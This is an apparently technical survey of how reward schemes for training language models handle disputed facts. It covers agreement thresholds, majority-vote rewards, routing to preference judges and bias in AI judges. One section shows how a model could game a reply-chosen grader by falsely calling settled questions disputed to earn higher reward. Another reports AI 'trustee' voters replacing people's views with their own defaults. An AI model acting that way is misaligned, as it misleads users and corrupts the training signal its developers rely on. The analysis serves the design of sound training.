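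A developer could make manipulation harder by requiring independent studies of similar quality on both sides before labeling a claim disputed, and by storing those studies with the label so that others can check them. The requirement would also delay recognition of genuine doubts, because the first sound study to contradict an accepted claim has no other studies supporting it yet.

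## Requiring several sources or judges to agree

An agreement threshold keeps a claim from counting as fact, or keeps an answer out of training, until enough sources or judges agree about it. Suppose a developer stores "true" for the employment claim only if four out of five economists accept it. Four decisions go into a rule like that:

- Who counts. The judges could be economists, published studies, different AI models, or several answers sampled from one model.
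- How many of them to ask.
- What share has to agree.
- What happens to the claims or answers below the line.

When sources or judges disagree about an item, the developer can drop it, give it no reward, widen the uncertainty attached to its score, or relabel it "disputed". These options have different effects under GRPO because the algorithm compares each answer with the rest of its group. Suppose the judges disagree about one answer in a group of eight. A reward of 0 would usually put that answer below the group's average, so training would push the model away from it even though the judges never agreed that it was bad. Dropping the answer would prevent it from affecting the model. If the judges disagree about the whole question, giving all eight answers 0 has the same effect as dropping the question, since equal rewards produce zero advantages.

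Relabelling a claim as disputed is the most far-reaching response to a failed vote, because it rewards the model for saying that the evidence conflicts. A failed vote is weak grounds for that reward, since the judges may have split because the claim is new, its wording was unclear, or one of them made a mistake.

### What unanimity is worth

The table is for five judges who are each right about a yes-or-no claim 80% of the time. It shows how many claims pass each of three thresholds, and how many of the passing verdicts are wrong. In the last two columns, all five judges follow one common source in a fifth of cases, and that source is also right 80% of the time.

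| Judges who must agree | Claims that pass, independent judges | Wrong verdicts among them | Claims that pass, some copying | Wrong verdicts among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 100% | 5.8% | 100% | 8.6% |
| 4 of 5 | 74% | 0.9% | 80% | 5.7% |
| 5 of 5 | 33% | 0.1% | 46% | 8.7% |

When judges are independent, requiring more of them to agree leaves fewer claims with a verdict but makes those verdicts more accurate. Requiring unanimity discards two-thirds of the claims, and about one in a thousand of the remaining verdicts is wrong.

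With some copying, about 9% of unanimous verdicts are wrong, no better than a simple majority. Unanimity may mean that the answer was easy or that every judge read the same thing. Accepting four out of five works better here, because a 4–1 split can only happen when the judges worked separately. Verdicts with exactly that split are wrong only 1.5% of the time.

Adding judges makes this worse. With ten judges and the same amount of copying, 14% of unanimous verdicts are wrong. Ten independent judges rarely all agree, but ten who copy the same source always do, so copied verdicts make up a larger share of the unanimous ones. As the panel grows, the error rate among unanimous verdicts approaches the shared source's own rate of 20%. A developer with money for more judges would do better to spend it finding judges who don't share a source.

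The table is also based on the assumption that judges are right more often than not. If the evidence on a claim is so weak that each of five judges is in effect tossing a coin, all five will agree 6% of the time, and at least four will agree 38% of the time. A four-out-of-five rule would therefore treat a random verdict as established fact for more than a third of such claims.

### How many wrong labels training can absorb

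Whether a strict threshold is worth the lost data depends on how much harm wrong labels do. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) measured that harm for RLVR in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They replaced some of the reference answers to mathematics, science and graph problems with the model's most frequent wrong answer, then trained Qwen and Llama models on the result with GRPO.

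Most models trained with up to 30% of the labels wrong did nearly as well on later tests as models trained on clean labels. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science even when 70% of the labels were wrong. Llama models got worse in those subjects once half the labels were wrong, as did Qwen models on graph problems.

On this evidence, cutting the error rate from 5.8% to 0.1% does not seem worth losing two-thirds of the data, but I would not apply that conclusion to disputed facts.

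Mathematics problems share methods, so a model that learns algebra from correctly labelled problems can still solve the ones with wrong labels. But a model can't work out how minimum wages affect employment from what it learns about other claims, so it can't correct a wrong label on that question in the same way.

One of the Llama results supports this. On mathematics, Llama's training reward rose almost equally fast however many labels were wrong, and Rahman and colleagues conclude that the model was memorising answers instead of learning to reason. Answering factual questions depends heavily on memory, so a model may memorise wrong labels for them just as easily. The tests also measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether noisy labels made the models overconfident.

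### Eight samples with the same mistake

The easiest way to get several judges is to ask one model several times. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested how far to trust the resulting agreement. They used an existing system that samples eight answers to a medical question from one model (Qwen3-8B in their main tests). If the answers disagree, the system looks up evidence and asks again, for up to eight rounds.

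| Questions | All eight agree in the first round | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical exams) | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medicine | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA (medical exams) | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert level) | 29% | 79.0% |

Eight independent judges, each right 80% of the time, would be unanimously wrong about once for every 65,000 times they were unanimously right. But on MedQA, the eight samples were unanimously wrong on 100 of 746 questions, because a model that has learned something false tends to repeat it. The last row is the most worrying for anyone who wants to use agreement on difficult claims, because agreement was least reliable there.

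Discussion between the samples didn't make their agreement more reliable. Consensus reached only in the fourth round was wrong 58.2% of the time. Those questions were harder, but the system also prompts the model to move towards agreement, so some of the consensus may come from the prompt.

Wang and colleagues tried to distinguish correct agreement from shared error by searching for evidence against each unanimous answer and rerunning the eight samples with that evidence. Wrong answers lost their majority in 14.0 to 26.5% of cases, depending on the benchmark, and right answers in 3.3 to 5.5%. On MedQA, telling the model to play devil's advocate without giving it evidence changed none of the verdicts, so the effect came from the retrieved evidence. The check helps, but at least 70% of the wrong answers survived it on every benchmark with this model.

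They wanted to decide when a medical system should decline to answer, and they didn't train a model on the results. A developer could run the same check before adding a unanimous verdict to an answer key. For the employment claim, the developer would find good evidence against either verdict, and a model that kept its answer might only be ignoring that evidence.

### Majority votes as rewards

Some training methods use the model's most common answer in place of an answer key. The model answers each question several times, and each answer that matches the most common one gets a reward of 1. If most answers assert the employment claim, the advantages are the same as with a key that lists the claim as "true".

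Voting also turns a slight lean into near certainty. If a model asserts the claim in 60% of its replies and denies it in the rest, assertions will win the vote in 68% of groups of five. Once training has raised the 60% to 70%, they will win in 84% of groups, and both percentages will keep rising as training continues.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Peek at the Answer*, followed this process on mathematics problems. Accuracy often rose at first and then fell sharply, and the model eventually gave the same final answer to whole batches of different problems. For their comparison, they used the best version from before the collapse. With Qwen2.5-7B, that version of the voting-trained model averaged 41.4% across nine benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for training on the correct answers and 29.5% before training. Rahman and colleagues found that voting helped only models with extra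 mathematical training. Another model improved for a while on science questions but collapsed after 500 steps.

In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the vote only picks which answer to check. A program then tries to prove that answer in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. If the proof succeeds, replies with that answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0.

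Proofs often fail, and the developer then needs a rule for what to do below the line. Rewarding the unproved winner would bring back the problems of voting, and giving every reply 0 would teach the model nothing. Chen and colleagues use a set of rewards that add up to zero:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} -c\,\alpha(1-\alpha) & \text{if reply } i \text{ gives the most common answer}\\ c\,\alpha^2 + \alpha\,(z_i-\bar z) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

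Here α is the share of replies that give the most common answer, and c is a penalty that the developer sets. For each minority reply, zᵢ is the share of the other minority replies that agree with it, and z̄ is the average of these shares. Suppose five of eight replies give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 20, and c is 1. If the proof fails, each 12 gets a reward of −0.23, each 15 gets +0.49 and the 20 gets +0.18. These rewards train the model away from the unproved answer 12 and towards the alternatives, especially 15.

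A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The program may have failed to translate the problem into Lean or to find a proof that exists, so the method can penalize a correct answer. In mathematics tests on three models, it still beat the other methods that don't use an answer key, and it roughly matched training on correct answers when each model had one attempt per problem.

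A Lean proof cannot settle how a wage rise affects employment, so the fallback would always apply to that claim. In the group from the first section, six replies assert the claim and two call the evidence mixed. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, each assertion gets −0.58 and each mixed reply gets +1.73, whatever the value of c. A "true" key would give the same advantages with the signs reversed.

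Two flat denials would have earned exactly the same reward, so the scheme does not reward caution. If mixed replies became the most common, they would be penalized instead. Training would keep pushing the model towards whatever it says less often, regardless of the evidence. The design depends on a check from outside the vote, which disputed facts lack.

### Removing answers that divide the judges

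In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) apply a threshold to the quality of answers. They build on Rubrics as Rewards, a method in which a language model scores each answer against a checklist written for the question. The choice of judge mattered a good deal. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on medical questions with each of five judges. Its score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions, rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge.

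The RaRE method uses two judges. If their ratings of an answer differ by more than 30% of the scale's range (1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5), the program replaces the answer's reward with the average reward of the answers it keeps. The answer's advantage is then zero, so the answer doesn't affect the update. The full version also gives more weight to the more confident judge, meaning the one whose probabilities cluster more tightly around one rating.

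| Judges | How their ratings are combined | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One judge | 0.296 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | One judge | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o mini | One judge | 0.339 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average, with removal | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Plain average, with removal | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence | 0.330 |
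| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini | Weighted by confidence, with removal | 0.364 |

With Gemini and DeepSeek as judges, removing about 5% of answers raised the score from 0.307 to 0.347. That is only slightly above the best single judge, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.337 to 0.357 and 0.329 to 0.349). With the other pair of judges, a plain average with removal did worse than either judge alone. The full version has a clearer lead, with an interval (0.353 to 0.374) above those of all the single judges.

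Those intervals probably understate the uncertainty. On a subset of 1,000 questions, Liu and colleagues tried several thresholds with Gemini and DeepSeek. The model scored 0.314 with no removal, 0.273 when the threshold removed 2% of answers, 0.330 at 5%, 0.301 at 9% and 0.251 at 14%. These differences more likely reflect variation between training runs than the effect of the threshold, since it is hard to see why removing 2% would do so much harm when removing 5% helps. The intervals leave out that variation because they come from resampling the test questions. The subset also came from HealthBench itself, which may make the chosen threshold look better than it is.

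On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Liu and colleagues repeated the training five times. The threshold, which they chose on separate questions, removed about 24% of answers. RaRE scored 0.412 against 0.406 for the best single judge, a difference that was not statistically significant.

They also point out that if one judge notices that an answer is dangerous and the other misses it, the two ratings will be far apart, and the removal rule will make the program discard the warning along with the answer.

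### Turning judge error into an interval

A developer can also keep doubtful answers and trust their scores less. In *Range-GRPO*, Lee, Noh and colleagues (2026) do this for questions without reference answers. They use a small set of labelled questions to measure how far scores based on an AI judge fall from the correct rewards. They then use those errors to build an interval around each new score, wide enough to contain the correct reward about 90% of the time. This guarantee holds only if new answers resemble the labelled ones, so they reweight the errors as training changes the model.

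Training then compares the answers in a group two at a time:

$$A_i = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\lambda}{h_i+h_j+\lambda}\,(c_i-c_j)$$

Here c is the middle of an answer's interval, h is half its width, G is the number of answers, and λ sets how much width matters. A comparison between two answers counts less when their intervals are wider.

In one example from their training logs, one of eight answers was wrong and had the interval 0 to 0.12. Six correct answers had 0.71 to 1, and another correct answer had 0.48 to 1. The last interval's midpoint is 0.738, just below the group's average of 0.740, so an ordinary comparison of midpoints would push the model slightly away from a correct answer. With λ = 1, the comparison with the wrong answer counts for a little more than the other six because the wrong answer's interval is narrow. This changes the advantage of the correct answer with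 the 0.48 to 1 interval from −0.002 to +0.003.

Lee and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,024 labelled mathematics problems and 1,024 unlabelled exam questions. It averaged 42.7% on mathematics and 56.6% on other subjects. The next-best methods with the same labels averaged 40.6% and 52.9%, and a model trained with labels for all the questions averaged 41.9% and 57.8%.

The intervals measure how often the judge is wrong on questions with known answers. A wide interval for a reply about the minimum wage would mean that the judge tends to misjudge similar replies, not that economists are divided. Wide intervals would also only reduce the judge's influence on training. If every reply had an interval 0.6 wide, each comparison would count for 62.5% of its usual weight at λ = 1, and a judge that prefers flat assertions would still train the model to make them.

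### A 95% consensus of scientists

For human experts, the philosopher Peter Vickers has proposed an unusually demanding threshold. Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, asks which scientific claims will last for as long as science continues. He recommends ignoring the studies themselves, which he calls first-order evidence, and looking only at what scientists think, or second-order evidence. A claim has to meet two criteria, which Vickers also set out in an article for general readers:

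1. At least 95% of scientists in the relevant field accept the label "established scientific fact" for the claim and would assert it with no reservations.
2. The field has many members, who work in many countries and approach the subject from different points of view.

Vickers's examples include the evolution of humans from fish and the spiral shape of the Milky Way. The smoking claim would surely pass and the employment claim would fail.

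The diversity requirement addresses the copying problem in the arithmetic above. Scientists with different training, methods and funding are less likely to share a mistake than eight samples from one model. But someone has to decide which scientists are relevant and how much diversity is enough. For example, labour economists and economists in general might give different answers about the minimum wage.

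Vickers developed the proposal to answer the objection that scientists have been sure before and turned out to be wrong. He argues that no claim meeting both criteria has ever been overturned. That is hard to verify because nobody surveyed the physicists of 1900. A historian has to estimate what share of them would have called a claim a fact, and may be quicker to decide that the community was too small or too uniform to qualify if they know the claim later failed.

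Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, separates the question of which criteria a claim must meet from the question of how people outside science could tell that it meets them. A developer filling in an answer key faces the second question, and surveying scientists is an obvious way to answer it. Vickers has proposed an Institute for Ascertaining Scientific Consensus to run such surveys. According to Coda Story, many scientists responded to a trial survey, but its question about the colour of grass started a debate over whether colour is a property of objects, and the data were almost worthless.

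Small surveys can't apply a 95% agreement threshold reliably. If 90% of a field accepts a claim, a random panel of 20 will still meet the threshold, with 19 or more in favour, 39% of the time. A random panel of 1,000 would almost never meet it.

A campaign to manufacture doubt could also keep a claim below the threshold by winning over only a little more than 5% of the field. And many claims that miss the threshold are not disputed. Scientists routinely add caveats to findings they accept, and no large international community has ever considered when a particular village got its first school. A developer could use the criterion to identify scientific claims that are safe to train on with true-or-false rewards, but would still need to sort the claims that fail it.

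### An expert panel that ends in one label

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes a working expert panel that the company Forum AI built to evaluate how AI models report the news. Senior experts set the standards, and two other experts apply them separately to each item. If the two disagree, a senior expert decides.

If the panel judges a disagreement to be "reasonable pluralism", meaning that competent people see the matter differently, a larger group of experts considers the item. If that group can't agree either, a majority vote decides the label. The stored label may therefore record only one side of a dispute that the panel recognised as reasonable.

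The panel also has an agreement threshold for each standard as a whole. Goldfarb and colleagues aim for an alpha of at least 0.67 between the two experts and revise the instructions when agreement is lower.

| What the experts judged | Alpha on new items | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source | 0.83 | 0.76 to 0.89 |
| Whether a source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.52 to 0.83 |
| Whether a response is neutral | 0.72 | 0.60 to 0.83 |
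| Political lean of a response that is not neutral | 0.65 | 0.51 to 0.78 |

Only the type of source clearly meets the threshold. Revising instructions until experts agree is sensible if the wording caused their disagreement, but experts can also learn to apply a doubtful rule consistently.

An AI judge built from these standards matched the experts' final labels well, with an F1 score of 0.86 on neutrality. The panel also plans to check the factual accuracy of news answers, the part closest to the employment claim, but Goldfarb and colleagues have not yet published a validation of it.

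The researchers acknowledge that a different panel of equally qualified experts might give different labels, and they intend to test this by recruiting more evaluators. They also recognise that a single label throws away ambiguity that may be meaningful, and they plan to mark such cases in future.

### Disagreement over answers and over facts

Judges can disagree about how good an answer is while experts agree on the facts in it, and the reverse is also possible.

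| | Judges agree on the answer's quality | Judges disagree on the answer's quality |
|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on the fact | Both judges like a clear reply that smoking causes lung cancer | One judge finds an accurate reply about smoking too long |
| Experts disagree on the fact | Both judges like a confident "yes" to the employment claim | One judge marks down the confident "yes" for ignoring contrary studies |

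A threshold on judges' ratings catches only the cases in the right-hand column, and the reply about smoking doesn't belong among them. If the checklist for the employment claim includes "says that the wage rise reduces employment", both judges will probably rate the flat assertion highly, and RaRE will keep it.

RaRE tested disagreement over quality as a training signal. JURY-RL tested agreement among a model's own answers to mathematics problems, and Range-GRPO tested errors by an AI judge on questions with known answers. None of them trained a model using a threshold for how much experts agree about a disputed fact.

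Such a test would need expert votes on a few hundred factual claims and two copies of one model. One copy would train on the majority verdict for every claim, and the other only on claims that passed the threshold. The most informative result would be how the second copy answers questions about the excluded claims. Fulay and colleagues' reward models leaned left even without political content in their training data, so excluding a claim may not stop a model from taking a side on it.

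## Sending disputed questions to preference judgment

Users can still ask about the employment claim if a developer leaves it out of the answer key, and the model will give some answer. The developer may want training to improve that answer. Routing sends disputed questions to a preference judge instead of a verifier.

### From question to reward

In the simplest design, the developer classes each question before the model answers it:

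1. A classifier, which may be a person or a language model, reads the question alone and labels it settled or disputed.
2. The model writes a group of replies.
3. The verifier or the preference judge scores each reply, depending on the question's label. The judge's scores might run from 0 to 1.
4. GRPO turns the scores into advantages.

The smoking claim goes to the verifier, and the policy claim goes to the judge. The employment claim also goes to the judge if "disputed" means that the evidence or the experts conflict.

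The classifier will make mistakes, and even a low error rate matters because most questions are settled. As an invented example, suppose 100 of 1,000 training questions are disputed, and the classifier catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the 900 settled questions. The judge then receives 135 questions, a third of which (45) have settled answers. If the judge favors balanced answers, it will reward false balance on those 45. The ten disputed questions that the classifier missed go to the verifier, which needs a reference answer for each, so the original problem remains for those ten.

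Real questions are also more mixed than the running examples. "Would a higher minimum wage help workers in my town?" involves a settled fact (the current minimum), a disputed one (the effect on jobs) and a value judgment (what counts as help). If a router labels the whole question disputed, it sends the settled part to preference judgment too.

### Letting the reply choose its judge

A developer could choose the grader based on the model's reply instead of the question, sending replies that commit to an answer to the verifier and replies that call the matter disputed to the preference judge. The developer then wouldn't have to classify every question in advance. A developer might build this system by accident, by using the judge as a fallback for any reply that the verifier can't match to the reference answer.

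The model can raise its reward by calling some settled questions disputed, because that label sends its reply to the preference judge. Suppose the judge gives balanced replies 0.7. On a settled question where the model has a 60% chance of being right, committing to an answer earns 0.6 on average, while calling the question disputed earns 0.7. The disputed label earns more whenever the model's chance of being right is below 70%.

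A penalty for wrong answers could set the same threshold for saying "I don't know". An unsure model can honestly give that reply, but if it said that experts disagree about the capital of Australia, the claim would be false however unsure the model was.

GRPO carries the incentive into training. Take a group of eight replies to a settled question, of which three are right, two are wrong and three call the matter disputed:

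| Reply | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | +0.93 |
| Calls the question disputed | 0.7 | +0.16 |
| Wrong | 0 | −1.63 |

The five committed replies average −0.10. If the model can learn which answer is right, the +0.93 will move it towards that answer. Otherwise, training moves it towards calling the question disputed.

Lowering the reward the judge gives helps only partly. On a yes-or-no question, a blind guess is right half the time, so a reward below 0.5 would remove the incentive to call the question disputed. On an open question, such as the year of an obscure treaty, a guess might be right 5% of the time, so even a reward of 0.1 would be better than guessing. A more reliable fix is to classify the question first and give 0 to any reply that calls a settled question disputed. The model then can't choose which questions go to the judge, unless it also writes its own training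 questions.

### Small gaps in preference scores

Routing based on the question avoids this exploit, but both kinds of reward are still used in the same training run. A verifier gives rewards of 0 or 1, while a preference judge may score four decent replies 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53. GRPO subtracts the mean, 0.515, and divides by the standard deviation, about 0.011, which gives advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. In a group with two right answers and two wrong ones, the advantages are +1 and −1. A gap of 0.03 in the judge's scores therefore pushes the model at least as strongly as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

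If the judge's score for the same reply varies by 0.02 between readings, much of that push is noise. A developer could change the division, at a price:

| Treatment of the group's standard deviation | Preference scores of 0.50 to 0.53 | Two right and two wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Divide by it | −1.34 to +1.34 | −1 to +1 |
| Don't divide | −0.015 to +0.015 | −0.5 to +0.5 |
| Add 0.1 to it, then divide | −0.13 to +0.13 | −0.83 to +0.83 |

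Without the division, which Damani and colleagues dropped for other reasons, the disputed questions have almost no influence. Adding a constant is a compromise. Its size should probably depend on how much the judge's scores vary when it reads the same reply twice, because a gap smaller than that variation carries little information.

Adding the two rewards on every question doesn't remove the problem. If all four replies pass a factual check, each gets the same extra point. That point cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, so the preference scores again produce advantages from −1.34 to +1.34.

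### Can a preference settle a fact?

The main objection to routing is that votes don't determine whether a factual claim, such as the employment claim, is true. Using a preference judge is easier to defend for the policy claim, though even there a vote shows only what the voters value.

Suppose 60% of judges believe that the wage rise reduces employment, 40% believe that it doesn't, and each judge picks the reply closest to their own belief. Judges then prefer a flat "yes" to a balanced reply by 60 to 40, and a balanced reply to a flat "no" by the same margin. The balanced reply now ranks above "no", which it tied with under the verifier, but it still ranks below "yes", so the model learns to assert the majority's belief.

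The size of the majority hardly matters under GRPO. By the formula in the first section, a reward model trained on a 60–40 split scores the preferred reply 0.41 higher, and one trained on a 51–49 split scores it 0.04 higher. In a group of four flat "yes" and four flat "no" replies, GRPO turns either gap into advantages of +1 and −1. An answer key that lists the claim as "true" would produce the same advantages.

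Reward models also track preferences less well on questions with several good answers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked three annotators to estimate, for 150 pairs of replies, how many people out of ten would prefer each reply. A then-popular reward model had a correlation of 0.80 with these estimates on questions with one correct answer, and 0.57 on questions with several acceptable answers. They then retrained the model with a margin term that required a larger gap between the two replies' scores when simulated annotators agreed more. An 8–2 vote gave a margin of 0.6, and a 5–5 vote gave 0. The correlation on questions with several acceptable answers rose to 0.63. The sample is small and the model is old, but the result fits the objection, since a reward model that predicts preferences poorly is even less reliable on facts.

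The best response to the objection is that a developer can ask judges which answer reports the evidence more accurately, treats both sides more fairly and leaves out less, rather than which one they agree with. Judges who disagree about the minimum wage could still agree that one answer leaves out half the studies.

This might work even if many judges ignore the instructions. In the 60–40 example, suppose a share f of the judges follow the instructions and choose the balanced reply, while the rest vote according to their beliefs. The balanced reply then gets f + 0.4(1 − f) of the votes against the flat "yes", which is a majority if f exceeds one-sixth. With an 80–20 split of beliefs, f must exceed three-eighths.

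The calculation assumes that the careful judges can tell which reply is accurate, which requires knowing the evidence. A judge who hasn't read the studies may find "the evidence is evenly divided" fairer than "the evidence leans towards a reduction", even if the second is correct. A judge may also mistake a longer reply for a more complete one. Along with the instructions, judges therefore need either evidence to check the replies against or existing knowledge of the field.

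### Preference scores with factual checks

One existing system gives the judge some of that help. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, built a reward from a preference score plus the results of whatever checks the question needs:

$$r = \lambda\, r_{\text{pref}} + \sum_{i \in A} w_i\, a_i$$

Here r_pref is the score from ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, A is the set of checks that a router selects, aᵢ is the result of check i, and λ and the wᵢ are weights. All the weights were 1.0, so the balance between preference and fact depended on the scales of the scores. The paper leaves adjusting the weights for each question to later work.

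The router is a language model that reads the question and a short description of two checks. One is for explicit constraints on the reply, such as a word limit, and the other is for facts. The factual check compares two replies at a time:

1. It finds a point on which the replies contradict each other.
2. It writes a search query that could resolve the contradiction.
3. It collects evidence, either from a search engine or from the language model's own knowledge.
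4. It scores each reply against the evidence.

On benchmarks where a reward system has to pick the better of two replies, the version built on GPT-4o mini averaged 72.5%, compared with 56.5% for ArmoRM alone. Replacing the factual check with a single score from the same language model reduced accuracy on RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks, from 73.1% to 54.0%. Using a search engine instead of the model's own knowledge lowered the average to 70.3%, perhaps because the search results included irrelevant material.

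Peng and colleagues also measured what the router's mistakes cost, by comparing it with a version that always chose the right check.

| Model running the system | RM-Bench, own router | RM-Bench, perfect routing | JudgeBench, own router | JudgeBench, perfect routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 73.1% | 76.7% | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.4% | 79.5% | 52.9% | 73.1% |

With perfect routing, the Llama version beat the GPT-4o mini version on both benchmarks, so its checks were good enough and its choice of checks had held it back. Deciding whether economists have settled a question is also harder than choosing between a factual check and a word count.

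They then used the Llama version to pick better and worse replies for training a 7-billion-parameter model with direct preference optimisation, which learns from such pairs without GRPO. The model's accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 54.8% before training. Training on pairs that ArmoRM chose from the model's own replies lowered it to 51.6%, while pairs chosen by the combined system raised it to 55.3%. This is direct evidence for the objection, since training on preference alone made the model slightly worse on facts and adding a factual check prevented the loss.

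The router has no class for disputed questions. It would send the employment claim to the factual check, because any reply would contain factual claims. If one reply said "yes" and the other "no", the check would search for evidence to resolve the contradiction and would have to score both replies on mixed evidence. It might do better at comparing a flat "yes" with a balanced reply, because the replies then differ on whether the evidence is settled, and a search can determine that.

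### Reward models that keep a split

A standard reward model gives each reply one number, so a reply that half the raters love and half hate can score the same as one that everybody finds mediocre. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these cases. A frozen language model turns the question and the reply into a list of numbers. Guided by that list, a small second network starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps to produce a reward, using the same technique as many image generators. Running the second network 32 times with fresh noise gives 32 rewards, which may cluster around one value or several.

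If clusters in the sampled rewards tracked real disagreement, a developer could use them to spot replies that divide people. Wang and colleagues checked this on replies that several people had rated from 0 to 4. For helpfulness, the rewards fell into separate clusters for 37.6% of the replies whose ratings differed by at most one point, 55.5% of those whose ratings differed by two or more, and 63.2% of those with both low and high ratings. Clusters were more common where people disagreed, but they are a weak sign of disagreement. Ratings differed by at most one point on 56.5% of the replies, so people would roughly agree on about 47% of the replies with clustered rewards.

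The model predicted ratings of correctness, which are closer to the employment claim, less well than ratings of helpfulness. For correctness, it was slightly less accurate than a baseline that predicted the same overall spread of ratings for every reply, on two of three measures of distance from the human ratings. It was more accurate than that baseline on all three measures for helpfulness.

Using the model as a training reward gave only modest gains. A chatbot trained with it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for chatbots trained with two ordinary reward models. The gain is hard to credit to the clusters, because the default method averages the 32 samples into one reward, which erases the split. A reply with half its samples at 0.2 and half at 0.8 gets 0.5, the same as a reply with every sample at 0.5.

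The paper also tries a rule that subtracts 0.4 standard deviations from the average score when choosing among finished replies. The divided reply would then get 0.38, and the undivided one would keep its 0.5. The rule improved the choices by less than half a percentage point in every test. It is still appealing for disputed questions because it favours replies that both camps can accept. But it would also favour replies too vague for anyone to object to, so it would need the accuracy instructions too.

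### Do AI judges take sides?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model as the judge. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested whether these models, which tend to sound balanced in conversation, also give balanced judgments. Their benchmark has about 900 questions from ten datasets, sorted into seven kinds of disagreement, including moral dilemmas, unsolved scientific problems and political controversies. Where human votes were available, they generally kept questions on which no answer had more than 70% of the votes.

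The study tested five models in three setups. In the first, the models answered questions and could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. In the second, they read an argument of up to 100 words for each side and either compared the two or scored each one separately from 0 to 10. In the third, they judged a three-round debate between two copies of a model. A judge counted as neutral if it declared a tie or gave equal scores. The table shows how many percentage points neutrality on controversial questions fell when each model moved from answering to judging.

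| Model | Comparing two arguments | Scoring arguments separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −84 | −46 | −75 |
| GPT-4o | −79 | −61 | −58 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −90 | −55 | −71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −96 | −66 | −35 |
| Mistral 7B | −87 | −68 | −59 |

Part of this fall is harmless. Radharapu and colleagues found that the quality of the reasoning and presentation affected the judges' choices, and choosing the better-argued of two essays doesn't mean endorsing its conclusion. But they also found that judges favored certain positions. On scientific questions with mixed results, such as whether cranberry juice prevents urinary infections, the judges tended to default to "no". Training with such a judge would teach a model to deny the employment claim, because the evidence on it is also mixed.

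The choice of judge mattered far more than the arguments. Claude 3.5 Haiku declared a tie in 8 to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62 to 65%, regardless of which of the five models debated. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently. The judges also never saw a balanced reply next to a one-sided one, which is the comparison that matters most for routing.

The benchmark also has a classification problem because it treats every question from a dataset as lacking consensus, including "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?" The researchers acknowledge that people may disagree about which questions belong in that category.

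Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, sorted policy proposals by whether experts agree on them, which is close to what a router would do. Ten proposals were contested, including a higher minimum wage, and five had expert support, such as fluoride in drinking water. GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 fictional voters. Four models then voted on each voter's behalf, both as a "delegate" that predicted the voter's own choice and as a "trustee" that estimated which outcome would serve the voter better in the short and long term.

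When trustees put most weight on the long term, their votes on the contested proposals moved towards the model's default position. The share of votes that matched the default rose from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o and from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet. The shift was largest for Republican voters, from 19% to nearly 62% across the four models. On the proposals with expert support, trustees mostly moved towards the experts' position. For example, average support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%.

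These votes were simulated and no model was trained on them, but the result is a reason for caution about asking an AI judge to look past people's stated preferences. The judge's own view may be an improvement on settled matters, but on contested ones it can replace the public's view with the model's. Asking "which reply is fairer?" leaves less room for this than asking "which outcome is best for this person?", though it doesn't remove the risk.

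The sorting also shows how easily facts and values mix. One of the five proposals with expert support was that schools should require vaccination. Experts agree that the vaccines are safe and effective, but whether to require them also depends on how much someone values parents' choice. A router that relied on expert agreement about the facts might send this question to a verifier and train the model to assert a policy.

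### Judges who hear both sides

Human judges bring their own beliefs, and a debate might make them more open to changing their minds. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge 121 claims about the disease that experts had checked against scientific papers. In a debate, one copy of GPT-4o argued that a claim was true and another argued that it was false. They cited sources over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In a "consultancy", a single copy argued for one side, which was the right one half the time.

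| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Debate, sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Consultancy, mainstream views | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Consultancy, sceptical views | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from the debates. In consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser, judges who started with the right answer ended up wrong about half the time when the consultant argued for the wrong one. In the conference version of the paper, Rahman and colleagues also report human results for climate claims, and put debate's overall advantage over consultancy at 4 to 10%.

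The judges' confidence estimates remained poor. Their Brier score after debates was 0.231, barely better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always stating 50%. After consultancies it was 0.335, which is worse than 0.25.

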